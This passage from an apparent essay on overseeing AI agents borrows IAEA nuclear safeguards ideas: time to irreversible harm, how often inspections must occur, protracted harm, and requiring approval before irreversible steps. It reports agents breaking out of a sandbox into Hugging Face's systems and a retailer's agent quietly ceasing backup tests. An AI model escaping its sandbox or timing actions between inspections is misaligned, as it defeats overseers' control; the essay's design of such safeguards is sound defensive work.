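The estimates assume that the country has already built the necessary factories, tested the process and made the bomb's other parts. They exclude the time for transport and final assembly. Inspectors therefore plan for a well-prepared violator, and the IAEA analyzes possible routes to a weapon without judging whether the country intends to follow one. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an older rule that the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. Longer delays may be acceptable where the IAEA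 has concluded that a country has no undeclared material or activities.

For an AI agent, the matching quantity would be the shortest time between the first step an overseer could detect and harm that nobody could undo. This time varies widely. Deleting a database with no backup takes seconds. Knight Capital's faulty trading program lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents took more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face's systems. The XZ backdoor would have needed about two months to reach a major release of Linux.

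If the time is 30 hours and overseers need two hours to respond, scheduled inspections can be at most 28 hours apart. Random inspections would have to happen about every nine hours on average to give a 95 percent chance of at least one within 28 hours. Overseers could also guarantee a maximum gap between inspections and add random ones within it.

Estimating the time is much harder for agents than for nuclear material. Inspectors know which materials can make a bomb and roughly how much it takes, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The conversion times also depend on chemistry and factories, which change slowly. An agent could do lasting harm in many ways, and its next version may be faster. Developers can give an agent a harmful goal in a realistic simulation and measure how long it takes, but another agent, or the same one on another attempt, might find a faster route.

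For a particular system, a cautious estimate is more realistic. The head of engineering could follow the IAEA and assume that the agent has already made its plan and obtained every password it needs. Somebody who knows the servers can then often say how long the final steps would take. This method only covers routes to harm that somebody has listed.

The IAEA also distinguishes an abrupt diversion from a protracted one, in which a country removes small amounts of material that add up over time. Inspectors look for the second kind by checking whether the total amount of material matches what should be there. The retailer could have compared the number of backup tests in the log with the number that should have taken place, and by November it would have found 35 missing.

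### Approval before irreversible steps

If an agent can do lasting harm in seconds, no inspection will come soon enough, but an overseer can require the agent to wait for permission. The IAEA can't hold back a country's next step in this way. Under Lindner's rule, the amount an agent may do before somebody evaluates it should be the largest step in which it could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. He described the rule for training agents with MONA, but it works equally well for agents in use.

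Applying it requires a list of dangerous steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of preventing an agent from fully deleting a file. They warn that such limits work best in settings people understand well, because elsewhere there are usually many ways to reach the same result and nobody knows which actions are risky. Steps that look harmless individually can also be irreversible together. For example, each of the XZ attacker's early changes deserved approval by itself.

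The retailer's agent did harm by no longer testing backups after March, so there was no dangerous command to approve. A better rule would have been to keep each old backup until a separate program had restored a newer one. When the testing stopped, old copies would have accumulated and filled the disks. People would have noticed the problem within weeks, while they still had a usable backup.

Approvals can quickly take up a lot of people's time. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each approval takes a person five minutes. If 1 percent of actions need approval, reviewing them takes an hour and 40 minutes a day. If 10 percent do, it takes almost 17 hours, and the reviewers will probably stop reading carefully. Waiting for approval also slows the agent. At five times human speed, it finishes an eight-hour job in 96 minutes, but four half-hour waits would lengthen this to three hours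 and 36 minutes, only about twice as fast as a person.

MONA and RLHS don't slow a finished agent down in this way, because they mostly add work during training. Lindner expects that collecting approval for MONA will probably cost more than the simpler training saves. An agent trained with MONA also remains limited to strategies that made sense to its overseers, which could be a serious loss in research but a minor one in server maintenance. RLHS requires a simulation for each rating, though it barely reduced customer satisfaction in the shopping study. Inspections take up the overseer's time but barely affect what the agent can do between them.

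Making a step reversible often costs less than supervising it. If the retailer kept tested copies of the database somewhere the agent couldn't reach, the agent could work on the live version without waiting for permission to make each change. The retailer would pay for the storage and the tests. Copies wouldn't undo a payment to a stranger or the leak of a customer list, so somebody would still have to approve in advance any step that could lead to either.
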